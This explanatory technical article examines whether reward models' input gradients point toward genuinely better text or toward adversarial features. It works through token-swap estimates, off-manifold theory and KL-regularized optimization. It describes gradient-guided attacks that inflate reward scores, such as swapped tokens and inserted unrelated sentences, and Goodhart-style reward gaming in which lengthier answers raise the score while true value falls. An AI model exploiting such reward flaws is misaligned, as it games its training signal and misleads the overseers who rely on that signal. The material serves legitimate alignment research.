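# Do reward model input gradients point toward better text or toward adversarial features?

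## What a reward model's input gradient is and how to test where it points

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots, because human raters cannot score the millions of responses that training requires. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute its input gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the response's numerical representation would raise the score fastest. Following that direction might produce text that people would judge better, or text that only the network scores highly, much as an image classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers have found both outcomes, and telling them apart requires being precise about what the gradient is and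 what counts as an improvement.

### From text to a score

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand entries. For each token, the network looks up a vector, called the token embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. All later computation depends on the text only through these vectors. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a reward model as a function of a list of vectors, R(e₁, …, e_L), which returns a score whether or not the vectors are rows of the table. A gradient needs this wider definition because it describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes, which are possible for a vector but not between words such as "good" and "great".

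Most reward models start out as language models. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) replaced the layer that predicts the next token in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a new layer that outputs a single number. They then trained the network on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where raters had chosen one response and rejected the other.

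The usual training rule comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. As *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) writes it, the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

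loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)).

If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of whole responses and has no term for the slope of the score with respect to any word, so training determines the input gradient only loosely.

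A reward model is a proxy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes its score from an unknown "ground truth reward" that the preference data reflect, and notes that the less accurately a reward model ranks pairs, the more often a change it favours will fail to raise the true reward. The paper also proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives almost equal scores to the responses the chatbot is likely to write.

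### The input gradient and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot with a reward model, also runs on gradients, but on different ones. The chatbot under training, or policy, writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights θ so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *BAPO* (2025) gives the usual formula for this policy gradient:

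∇θ J = E[ Σₜ ∇θ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎) · Aₜ ].

Here J is the expected reward, π is the probability that the policy gives to each token, and the advantage Aₜ measures how much better the choice turned out than expected. The derivatives apply to the policy's log-probabilities, and the reward enters only through Aₜ, as a number that scales the update. A person's rating or a software test result would work equally well. *REAL* (2026) points out that the derivation assumes the reward does not explicitly depend on the policy's weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback never differentiates the reward with respect to the text.

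The input gradient is that missing derivative. For the token at position t, it is fₜ = ∂R/∂eₜ, a vector with as many coordinates as the embedding. One backward pass through the reward model, with its weights fixed, computes this vector for every position. Suppose two responses score 3 and 1. A policy gradient raises the probability of the tokens in the first and lowers that of the tokens in the second, without information about which words caused the difference. The input gradient of the second response indicates which changes at each position would raise its score, at least near the current text.

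A reward model's input gradient can disagree with the policy update. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) translates the input gradient into changes in the policy's token probabilities, then takes its inner product with the policy update at each position. When this product is negative, the update reinforces a token because the whole response did well, even though the reward model's local gradient points toward making that token less likely.

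### The first-order estimate of a token swap

A writer, human or machine, cannot move an embedding by a small amount. The available moves are swaps of one token for another, and to apply the gradient to a swap one treats it as a step in a straight line. Hold every other token fixed, let e be the current embedding at one position and let e′ be that of a candidate replacement. A Taylor expansion of the score gives

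R(e′) = R(e) + (e′ − e) · f + terms that grow with the square of the distance and faster.

Dropping the later terms leaves the first-order estimate that the score changes by about (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient. The idea goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. *HotFlip* represents each character as a list with a single one and zeros elsewhere, and estimates the effect of replacing *a* with *b* as the derivative for *b* minus the derivative for *a*. Multiplying such a list by the embedding table gives the embedding, so the two estimates agree.

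The estimate is useful because it is fast. A 200-token response with a vocabulary of 100,000 allows about 20 million single-token swaps, and scoring them exactly would take one run of the reward model per swap. Estimating all their scores takes one forward pass, one backward pass and some multiplication. Most gradient-based search algorithms for optimizing prompts use the estimate to shortlist swaps.

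An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how it can mislead. Suppose that the score depends on one token's vector (u, v) as R = 4u + v − u², and that the current token lies at (1, 1), where the score is 4. The derivative with respect to u is 4 − 2u, which equals 2 at this point, and the derivative with respect to v is 1. The input gradient is therefore (2, 1). Three tokens could replace the current one:

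| Candidate | Embedding | Step from current token | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | +2 | +1 |
| B | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | +1.5 | +1.25 |
| C | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | +6 | −3 |

The estimate ranks C first by a wide margin, at 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. Yet C's true score is 16 + 1 − 16 = 1, well below the current 4. The slope in u shrinks as u grows and turns negative beyond u = 2, so a step of length 3 goes past the maximum and far down the other side. The estimate leaves out the squared step in u, which subtracts only 0.25 points from B's score but 9 from C's. The estimate also ranks the two good candidates in the wrong order.

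Real embedding tables cause the same problem because a token's nearest neighbours may be much farther away than the distance over which the network is roughly linear. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports a search in which the tokens with the best gradient values did not reliably lower the loss. The researchers compared this to taking steps that are too large. They fixed it by excluding candidates with extreme values and rejecting swaps that brought too little improvement. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models mishandle, searches only a small set of nearby tokens for the same reason.

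Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, applied the estimate to a reward model that scores steps of mathematical reasoning. They estimated how much the score would change if a neutral "null" token replaced each token, and gave the more influential tokens a larger share of the reward during training. They say the estimates may be "noisy or imprecise". Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% with the padding token, a real vocabulary entry, as the null token, and 51.4% with a vector of zeros, which did not appear in the reward model's training. Both were higher than the 48.0% from training on final answers alone, so a rough estimate can still be useful.

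### Adversarial examples, adversarial features and the data manifold

A bad estimate is fairly harmless because scoring the new text reveals the error. A swap that raises the score without improving the text is a harder case.

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that a model scores wrongly but that would not mislead people. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P in a news item about Soweto, and their classifier went from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". Crowd workers classified altered articles correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the originals, which suggests that the changes left the meaning almost intact.

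Changing whole words, by contrast, can change what a text means. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, a classifier should change its prediction, and the gradient that suggested the swap reflects a real difference in sentiment. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Within these limits, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. One successful attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a review that was clearly hostile overall. Adversarial changes are harder to distinguish from real improvements for a reward model than for a topic classifier, because almost any change of wording might make a response slightly better or worse.

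An adversarial feature is a pattern in the text that raises the reward model's score without making the response better by human judgement. Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences into good responses, and their standard reward model's score went up in 2.3% of cases. Something as ordinary as an enthusiastic tone could also be an adversarial feature if raters happened to choose enthusiastic answers in the training pairs.

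The data manifold is the small region of input space where natural inputs lie. With text, an optimizer can leave it in two ways. It can use vectors that don't correspond to any token, such as a soft embedding, which is an average of several token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. Reward models see only real tokens in training, and Tejaswi and colleagues assume that scores become less reliable as the input moves away from the nearest real token. The optimizer can also arrange real tokens in an order that nobody would write. In both cases the inputs are unlike the model's training data, so human preferences have had little influence on its gradient there. A reward model can also fail on the manifold, as it does with the enthusiastic answer, which is natural text.

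### Five tests of better text

No single measurement can show whether a gradient has improved a response, so each of the five tests below rules out a different explanation for a rising score.

| Test | Passing shows | Failing shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Real tokens:** the score rises when the reward model evaluates the finished text | The gradient predicted the model's own behaviour correctly | The step was too large, or the gain existed only for vectors that match no token |
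| **Independent judge:** a person or model that was not the target of the optimization also rates the text higher | The gain extends beyond the reward model | If the score rose anyway, the change probably used an adversarial feature |
| **Readability:** the text remains fluent | The text is still close to natural language, though it may be worse | The text has left the data manifold and its score deserves little trust |
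| **Matched baseline:** the gain exceeds that of random or language-model-proposed changes under the same selection step | The gradient itself contributed | Trying many candidates and keeping the best explains the gain |
| **Transfer:** a second reward model also scores the text higher | The two models share the direction, as a sign of quality or as a common flaw | The direction is probably peculiar to one network |

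The real-token test is the easiest to pass and the least informative about quality. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) measured how well a perfect search would do without using gradients. A language model judged complete answers to small tasks, and the score was its probability of "Yes, this is correct". On 51 logic puzzles small enough to score every possible answer, the highest-scoring answer was right in only 21. On 64 short forms, it was right in 57. The same model's score was therefore a good target for the forms but a poor one for the puzzles, and a better search could not have fixed the puzzle results.

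A judge can catch errors of this kind if it is independent of the reward model. Tejaswi and colleagues used reward gradients to steer language models that fill in masked tokens over many rounds, and had a separate 72-billion-parameter model grade the results. With up to three or four gradient steps per round, the reward and the judge's grade rose together on two of three sets of prompts. Beyond four steps the judge's grade collapsed, which would have been much harder to detect from the reward alone. A judge that is itself a language model may share some of the reward model's biases, such as a bias toward long answers, so agreement among human raters is stronger evidence.

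Researchers usually measure readability with a reference model, an unmodified language model whose probabilities indicate how natural a text is. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a language model, and subtracts a penalty when the average token becomes too improbable. This measure is crude, because repetitive text can be very probable and a harmless misspelling can be improbable. It can flag text to inspect, but it doesn't show whether probable text is true or helpful.

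The test that experimenters most easily overlook is a matched baseline, which runs the same search without the gradient. Any procedure that tries hundreds of edits and keeps the best-scoring ones will raise the score, even if it picks the edits blindly. Tamber and colleagues ran three kinds of edit through an identical search. At each step, the search kept 16 versions of a rejected response and tried 16 changes to each, stopping when a version outscored the chosen response or after 512 steps. Against their standard reward model, swaps picked by gradient succeeded for 95% of responses, after 94 steps on average. Crude edits, such as deleting words or swapping letters, succeeded for 93% after 98 steps. Swaps that a language model proposed as plausible in context succeeded for 99% after only 49. The gradient therefore did only slightly better than crude edits and clearly worse than the language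 model's swaps, which were proposed without using the reward model's internals. However, the test measures only scores, so it doesn't show whether some of the edits made the rejected response better.

Controls can also isolate what the gradient contributes to a training method. Hu and colleagues gave each token a larger share of the policy update where that update agreed with the reward gradient. Starting from the base version of Qwen3 14B, their method won 49.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of responses, against 37.4% for ordinary training. The win rate fell to 32.6% when they shuffled the same weights among the positions of each response, and to 1.5% when they kept the sizes of the two gradients but discarded the angle between them. Direction seems to have mattered in that experiment, although for the instruction-tuned version of the model the gain over ordinary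 training was under one point and smaller than the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues found the opposite tendency in mathematics, where accuracy was 52.6% when they used the sign of each token's estimated influence and 53.8% when they ignored it. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues compare a token with alternatives that the policy might actually have written, while Wu and colleagues compare it with padding, which almost never occurs inside a response.

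Transfer is weak evidence of quality when the two reward models have much in common, because models with the same base network or preference data can acquire the same flaw. Tamber and colleagues note that adversarial prompts built by gradient-guided swaps sometimes work on language models other than the one they were built to attack. A failure to transfer is easier to interpret, unless the second model is less accurate than the first.

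A single gradient can also combine useful and adversarial directions. In the example above, suppose v tracks how accurate a word is and u tracks an enthusiastic tone that adds nothing to the answer. The gradient (2, 1) then has a large adversarial component and a smaller useful one. Candidate B gains an estimated 1 point from tone and 0.5 from accuracy, so an independent judge might well approve of it. Candidate A gains from tone alone. A fourth token at (1, 2) would gain 1 point from accuracy alone, and the estimate would rank it last of the four. Which component ends up in the text depends on the tokens available, any penalty for unnatural wording and how far the optimizer goes. The same reward model can therefore pass the tests under one procedure and fail them under another.

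## Theory: what preference training does and does not fix about the gradient

More preference data makes a reward model's scores more accurate, but for text it does not necessarily improve the gradient. Raters can compare only real texts, while the gradient describes how the score changes immediately around a real text, at points in embedding space that correspond to no text.

### Equal scores, different gradients

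The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so two reward functions that give every token sequence the same score have the same loss on any set of comparisons, however large. Their input gradients can still be completely different.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how. The score was R = 4u + v − u², the current token lay at (1, 1), and the possible replacements lay at A (2, 1), B (1.5, 1.5), C (4, 1) and a fourth point, D (1, 2). Now add the term

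g(u) = k · (u − 1)(u − 1.5)(u − 2)(u − 4).

This term is zero at all five tokens, so it changes none of their scores. Its slope at u = 1 is −1.5k, however, so the gradient at the current token changes from (2, 1) to (2 − 1.5k, 1). The first-order estimates change with it:

| Replacement | True change | Estimate with k = 0 | Estimate with k = 2 | Estimate with k = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | −1 | +5 |
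| B | +1.25 | +1.5 | 0 | +3 |
| C | −3 | +6 | −3 | +15 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Comparing real tokens could not distinguish these three functions. With k = 2, the gradient points away from C, the worst replacement, and with k = −2, it points toward C even more strongly than before. The same construction works for a full vocabulary in thousands of dimensions. Near each token, we can add a term that slopes in any direction and fades to zero before the next token.

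The scores do determine the average slope along the straight line between two tokens, because the difference between the tokens' scores equals that average times the line's length. Between the current token and A, all three functions have an average slope of 1, although they start with slopes of 2, −1 and 5. The gradient at a token therefore predicts the effect of a swap well only if the slope changes little on the way to the replacement. Real networks are unlikely to contain terms as contrived as g, but the preference loss does not require them to be smooth between tokens. Their smoothness comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

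Digital images are discrete too, but they allow much smaller steps than text does. A colour channel usually has 256 levels, so the derivative closely approximates the effect of changing a pixel by one level.

### Logits and log-probabilities

A well-known proof about image classifiers seems to make the same point, but it applies to a narrower case. A classifier computes a raw number fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

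p(i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) added the same arbitrary function g(x) to every logit. The factor exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same at every input, but each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g.

This proof concerns the gradient of a logit. The gradient of a log-probability is

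∇log p(i | x) = ∇fᵢ(x) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇fⱼ(x),

and a shared shift adds ∇g to the first term and subtracts it again in the second, because the probabilities sum to one. The distinction matters for Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, who use the proof to argue that an ordinary classifier's gradients may be unreliable for steering an image generator. Their steering method uses the log-probability gradient, which the shift leaves untouched.

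Their conclusion may still be right, for a different reason. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency term, ε · sin(mx), to the loss itself. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 10 in each coordinate. Log-probability gradients can therefore also vary widely between classifiers with almost the same loss. Kawar and colleagues point out that adversarial training limits this variation because it uses the model's gradient to construct the training inputs, so changing the gradient also changes the loss.

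The shared-shift argument does not apply to a reward model, even though its output is a single unnormalized number, like a logit. Adding a function of the response to the reward generally changes the difference between the rewards for y⁺ and y⁻. Adding a function of the prompt alone leaves that difference unchanged, but it has no effect on the gradient with respect to the response. The freedom in a reward model's gradient comes from the space between texts, where training does not directly constrain the reward. The shared-shift argument does apply to a language model that judges responses by answering "Yes" or "No", because it is a classifier over tokens. Anyone who differentiates its verdict should therefore use the log-probability of "Yes" rather than the logit.

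### Slopes that training leaves in place

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that, in one simple setting, the gradient that the data do not determine is not small. The network has two layers, and only the first is trained. All the training inputs lie in a flat subspace of the input space, like points on a sheet of paper in a room.

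Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector by adding multiples of training inputs. Every such change lies within the subspace, so the part of each weight vector that is perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training. Let d be the dimension of the input space, ℓ the number of dimensions that the data leave unused, m the number of neurons and k the number active at a given data point. With high probability, the perpendicular part of the input gradient has a length of at least

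√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the neurons are active and the data leave half the dimensions unused, this bound is about 0.35, however long training lasts. Melamed and colleagues also prove that when the network is narrow enough relative to ℓ, a perturbation in the unused dimensions that is much smaller than the input can flip the classifier's decision. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large weights reduces the effect.

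*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) applies this analysis to text and notes that the number of unused dimensions cannot be calculated exactly for real data. A reward model departs from the theorem's assumptions. Its vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates, so the embeddings probably leave no direction completely unused. Its initial weights are also not random, because they come from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. The mechanism could still operate to a lesser degree. If natural text varies little along some direction, the data constrain the slope there only weakly, and much of the slope left by pretraining may remain.

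High accuracy on new data doesn't guarantee that a model's gradient stays on the data manifold. The tangent space at a point on the manifold consists of the directions in which one can move slightly and stay on the manifold. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) constructs a classification problem on which an idealized network makes no test errors, yet its gradient lies in the tangent space for more than 49% of inputs and is perpendicular to it for more than another 49%. Bordt and colleagues chose the problem to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often real networks behave this way. But it does show that a reward model's gradient may point off the manifold even if the model ranks held-out pairs well.

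### Combining the reward with a reference model

Developers seldom maximize a reward model's score alone. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's distribution over responses, q, moves away from the distribution p of a reference model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y)), which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For a fixed prompt, the objective is

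J(q) = Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · KL(q, p),

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible q has a simple form. Define

p\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · [log p\*(y) − log p(y) + log Z]. Substituting this expression into the objective cancels the terms in log p and leaves

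J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q, p\*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when q equals p\*. The optimum is therefore the reference distribution with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). A one-point rise in reward offsets a fall in reference probability by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Since Z is the same for every response, the gradient of the log of this combined distribution is

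∇log p\*(y) = ∇log p(y) + ∇r(y)/β.

The reward gradient is thus only one of two terms. The other points toward more natural text, and an optimizer that follows the reward gradient alone is solving a different problem, with no penalty for leaving the reference distribution. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms in Langevin sampling, which takes noisy steps along the combined gradient.

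The reference term can oppose a change that makes text improbable, even when the reward model has a steep and meaningless slope in that direction. It cannot correct the slope, and the reward will outweigh it if β is small enough. It also has no information about quality beyond what the text's probability reflects, so it will not oppose a change that makes the text worse but keeps it probable.

Language models learn from real token sequences, so training determines the derivative of the reference term's log p with respect to an embedding no better than it determines the derivative of r. Image diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have an advantage here because they learn to estimate ∇log p directly, at noisy inputs that fill the space between images. A text optimizer can avoid the problem by calculating log p for actual candidate texts, which requires no derivative.

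### A worked example with quality and an artefact

Suppose that responses differ along two coordinates. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 in natural text. The other coordinate is an artefact, a quirk of wording that readers don't care about, and natural text varies little along it, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both coordinates have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero, and they are independent. The reward is

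r = quality + 5 × artefact,

so its slopes are 1 and 5.

The raw gradient (1, 5) has length √26, about 5.1. A step of length 1 along it moves 0.20 in quality and 0.98 in artefact. This puts the artefact coordinate almost ten standard deviations from its mean and raises the reward by 5.1. Quality contributes only 4% of that increase.

The reference distribution changes this outcome. Its log-probability is −quality²/2 − 50 × artefact², plus a constant, so the combined gradient is

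- for quality: −quality + 1/β
- for artefact: −100 × artefact + 5/β

Setting both to zero gives the mean of the combined distribution, which is 1/β in quality and 0.05/β in artefact. In general, each coordinate's mean moves by its natural variance times its reward slope, divided by β. The artefact moves less than quality because its variance is a hundred times smaller, even though its slope is five times as steep.

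Lowering β to 0.1 moves the mean to 10 in quality and 0.5 in artefact, which are ten and five standard deviations above the natural means. Only about one natural response in 3.5 million would have an artefact value that high, and essentially none would have quality that high.

| Procedure | Quality | Artefact | Artefact in standard deviations | Quality's share of the reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
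| Unit step along the raw gradient | 0.20 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 4% |
| Mean of combined distribution, β = 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Mean of combined distribution, β = 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 80% |

The reference distribution fixes the direction of movement at 20 parts quality to 1 part artefact, and β sets only the distance. In the example, quality rises without limit as the distance grows because the reward is exactly linear. A real reward model's training data contains no responses ten standard deviations better than average, so its slope there is an extrapolation, and a coordinate that tracked quality in the training data may no longer track it.

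An optimizer can also stop before it reaches this balance. At the centre of the natural data ∇log p is zero, so the first step follows the reward gradient alone. With β = 1, a step size of 0.01 and no added noise, that step moves artefact to its balance value of 0.05 but quality only to 0.01. Quality reaches 0.10 after ten steps and 0.63 after a hundred. Because the steep, narrow direction settles first, a short run can give a poor mixture even when the combined objective is sound.

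Guo, Yuan and colleagues prove more general versions of these results for diffusion models in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024). If the data lie in a flat subspace and the reward's gradient is perpendicular to it, adding the raw gradient at each denoising step pushes samples out of the subspace. They therefore differentiate the reward through the model's prediction of the noise-free result. This passes the gradient through the denoiser, which suppresses the directions in which natural data do not vary. In the quality example, when signal and noise are equally strong, this would reduce the slopes from 1 and 5 to 0.71 and 0.07.

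For a simplified diffusion model with this kind of guidance, Guo and colleagues show that the average sample approaches the point that maximizes the reward minus a penalty for distance from the data's mean. For a linear reward, this solution has the same form as the one above. The penalty is stronger in directions of low variance, and it keeps samples short of the reward's maximum. In simulations, they removed this limit by repeatedly retraining the generator on its own guided samples. The reward then reached its maximum, but because the reference model was no longer fixed, it stopped keeping the samples natural. They left the region of the original data, and errors outside the subspace grew.

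### The off-manifold robustness theorem

The other way to improve the direction is to change the reward model so that its gradient stays close to the data manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give an exact condition for this in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They assume that the model f is differentiable and that the data lie on a smooth manifold, which has a tangent space at each point x. They define two ratios.

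The first measures sensitivity to noise. Let u be random Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, and let u₍off₎ be the part of it perpendicular to the tangent space. The ratio is

ρ₁ = E[(f(x + u₍off₎) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where E denotes an average over the noise. A small ρ₁ means that off-manifold noise accounts for little of the model's total response to noise. The second ratio, ρ₂, is the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part divided by the squared length of the whole gradient. The theorem is that ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal in the limit of very weak noise.

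The proof uses the fact that, for very weak noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f · u. The average of its square is the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is only off-manifold, the gradient's off-manifold part replaces the full gradient in this formula. Dividing the off-manifold average by the full average cancels the variance and leaves the ratio of the squared lengths. In the quality example, both ratios equal 25/26, or 96%, if the artefact direction counts as off-manifold.

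The theorem is an identity, so it explains good gradients only if there is a separate reason for models to ignore off-manifold noise. Srinivas and colleagues provide one for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true probability of each class given the input. With equally common classes, its gradient is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇log p(x | j).

Each gradient on the right describes how the density of natural images in one class changes, and the paper assumes these gradients are tangent to the manifold. The classifier's gradient is a weighted sum of them, so it is also tangent, and by the theorem the classifier is robust off the manifold.

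A similar argument shows that irrelevant parts of the image drop out of the gradient. If the background is independent of whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, it contributes the same vector to the density gradient for both classes, and subtracting the weighted average cancels it. The remaining gradient lies on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold, which contains only the parts of the input that help predict the label. Because natural images have zero density off the manifold, the argument needs a slightly noisy version of the data that gives every point nonzero density.

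Trained networks are not Bayes-optimal. For them, the paper hypothesizes that penalizing the size of the gradient shrinks off-manifold slopes more than on-manifold ones, and its measurements on image classifiers support this. The proposed explanation is that the penalty treats all directions alike, but only the on-manifold slopes help tell the classes apart, so shrinking them lowers accuracy and shrinking the off-manifold slopes does not.

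In a linear version of the quality example, suppose the reward model is fit by least squares with a penalty of strength λ on the squared slopes. The penalty multiplies each slope by v / (v + λ), where v is the variance of that slope's feature. With λ = 0.1, the slope on quality falls from 1 to 0.91 and the slope on the other feature falls from 5 to 0.45, so the gradient points mostly toward quality. With λ = 1, the slopes fall to 0.50 and 0.05, which turns the gradient further toward quality but halves the model's sensitivity to it.

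### Why the theorem does not apply directly to text

Real token sequences are isolated points in embedding space, so they have no tangent directions and every direction away from them is off-manifold. ρ₁ and ρ₂ therefore both equal 1 for any reward model whose gradient isn't zero. The theorem still holds, but it no longer separates good gradients from bad ones. The theorem's limit of very weak noise doesn't help either, because weak noise stays in the empty space around one token, and we want the gradient to predict the effect of moving to another token.

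The argument about Bayes-optimal classifiers also changes. Suppose two equally common tokens are a distance of 1 apart, the second scores one point higher, and their embeddings have Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added. The best prediction of the score from a noisy embedding then rises along an S-shaped curve between the tokens. With s = 0.2, the slope at the lower-scoring token is only about 0.0001, because a noisy embedding near that token almost certainly came from it. The ideal model is nearly flat at every real token, so its gradient is almost useless to an optimizer. With s = 0.5, the slope is 0.42 and points toward the better token, but 16% of noisy embeddings are now closer to the wrong token. The noise has to be comparable to the distance between tokens before the ideal gradient becomes informative, and that much noise also blurs the distinctions between words.

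One could build a substitute for the tangent space, for example from the differences between the embeddings of words that make sense in the same context. A reward model that responded mainly to those differences would have a more useful gradient for choosing swaps. But the substitute would depend on which words one included, and no theorem guarantees that people would consider the changes the gradient points toward to be improvements.

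### Flaws within natural text

All these remedies target off-manifold errors. They do not remove flaws within natural text, such as a taste for length that a reward model learns from raters who tended to choose longer answers. Add length to the example, measured in standard deviations, with a reward slope of 0.5:

| Feature | Natural standard deviation | Reward slope | Unit step along raw gradient | Shift of combined mean, β = 1 |
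|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Artefact | 0.1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Length | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

Length is the smallest component of the raw gradient, but once the reference distribution has suppressed the artefact, length shifts ten times as much as the artefact does. A naturalness term penalizes changes least in the features that vary most in natural text, and most stylistic preferences concern such features. Raising β reduces the shifts in quality and length equally, so no value of β removes the preference for length while keeping the gain in quality.

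If longer responses also waste the reader's time, the bias can eventually reverse the gain. Suppose the true value of a response is its quality minus the square of its excess length. The average gain in true value is then 1/β − 0.25/β², which is 0.75 at β = 1, peaks at 1 at β = 0.5 and falls back to zero at β = 0.25. Meanwhile, the gain in the reward model's average score keeps growing, from 1.5 to 3 to 6 points. At β = 0.25 the average response is two standard deviations longer than usual. About one natural response in 44 is longer than that, so a response of this length would not seem odd to a reader or be unusual under a reference model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds the same pattern in many simulated decision problems, where optimizing an imperfect reward past a critical point lowers true performance, and derives a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the decline.

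Off-manifold robustness does not remove the raters' taste for length either. Length helps to predict which response raters chose, so it is part of the signal, and a Bayes-optimal reward model would reproduce that taste exactly. The reference distribution can also introduce a bias. If better answers tend to be longer in natural text, with a correlation of 0.5, a reward for quality alone shifts the mean by 1 in quality and 0.5 in length. A developer who wants to remove the taste for length has to change the preference data or the reward, for instance by having raters compare responses of similar length.

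## Experiments on image classifiers: when gradients look meaningful to people

The input gradient of an image classifier has a value for every pixel, so people can view it as an image and judge whether it shows anything. For an ordinary classifier, it usually looks like static. Experiments in 2018 and 2019 showed that this static can carry information about what is in the picture, and that training a classifier to resist attacks can replace the static with recognizable shapes. Later work has narrowed both findings.

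### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) divided the patterns a classifier can use into robust and non-robust features in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, and proved that a classifier's accuracy can conflict with its resistance to attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formalized the distinction and tested it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

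They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y · f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

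A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in natural images, but a small change to the pixels can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training lowers the loss equally well with robust or non-robust features.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They followed an ordinary classifier's gradient to alter each training image until the classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. If spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, the largest permitted change would shift each value by about two of the 256 brightness levels. To a person, the new training set looks like unaltered photographs with mostly wrong labels. Yet a new classifier trained only on this set correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for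 a classifier trained on the original images.

A second version chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so that every picture of a cat, for example, carried the label "deer". A classifier that learned from the visible cats would label every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned mainly from the alterations. This means the alterations that changed the first classifier's output from "cat" to "deer" contained patterns also found in real photographs of deer. On a set of larger photographs in nine classes, the first version gave 87.9% and the second gave 64.4%.

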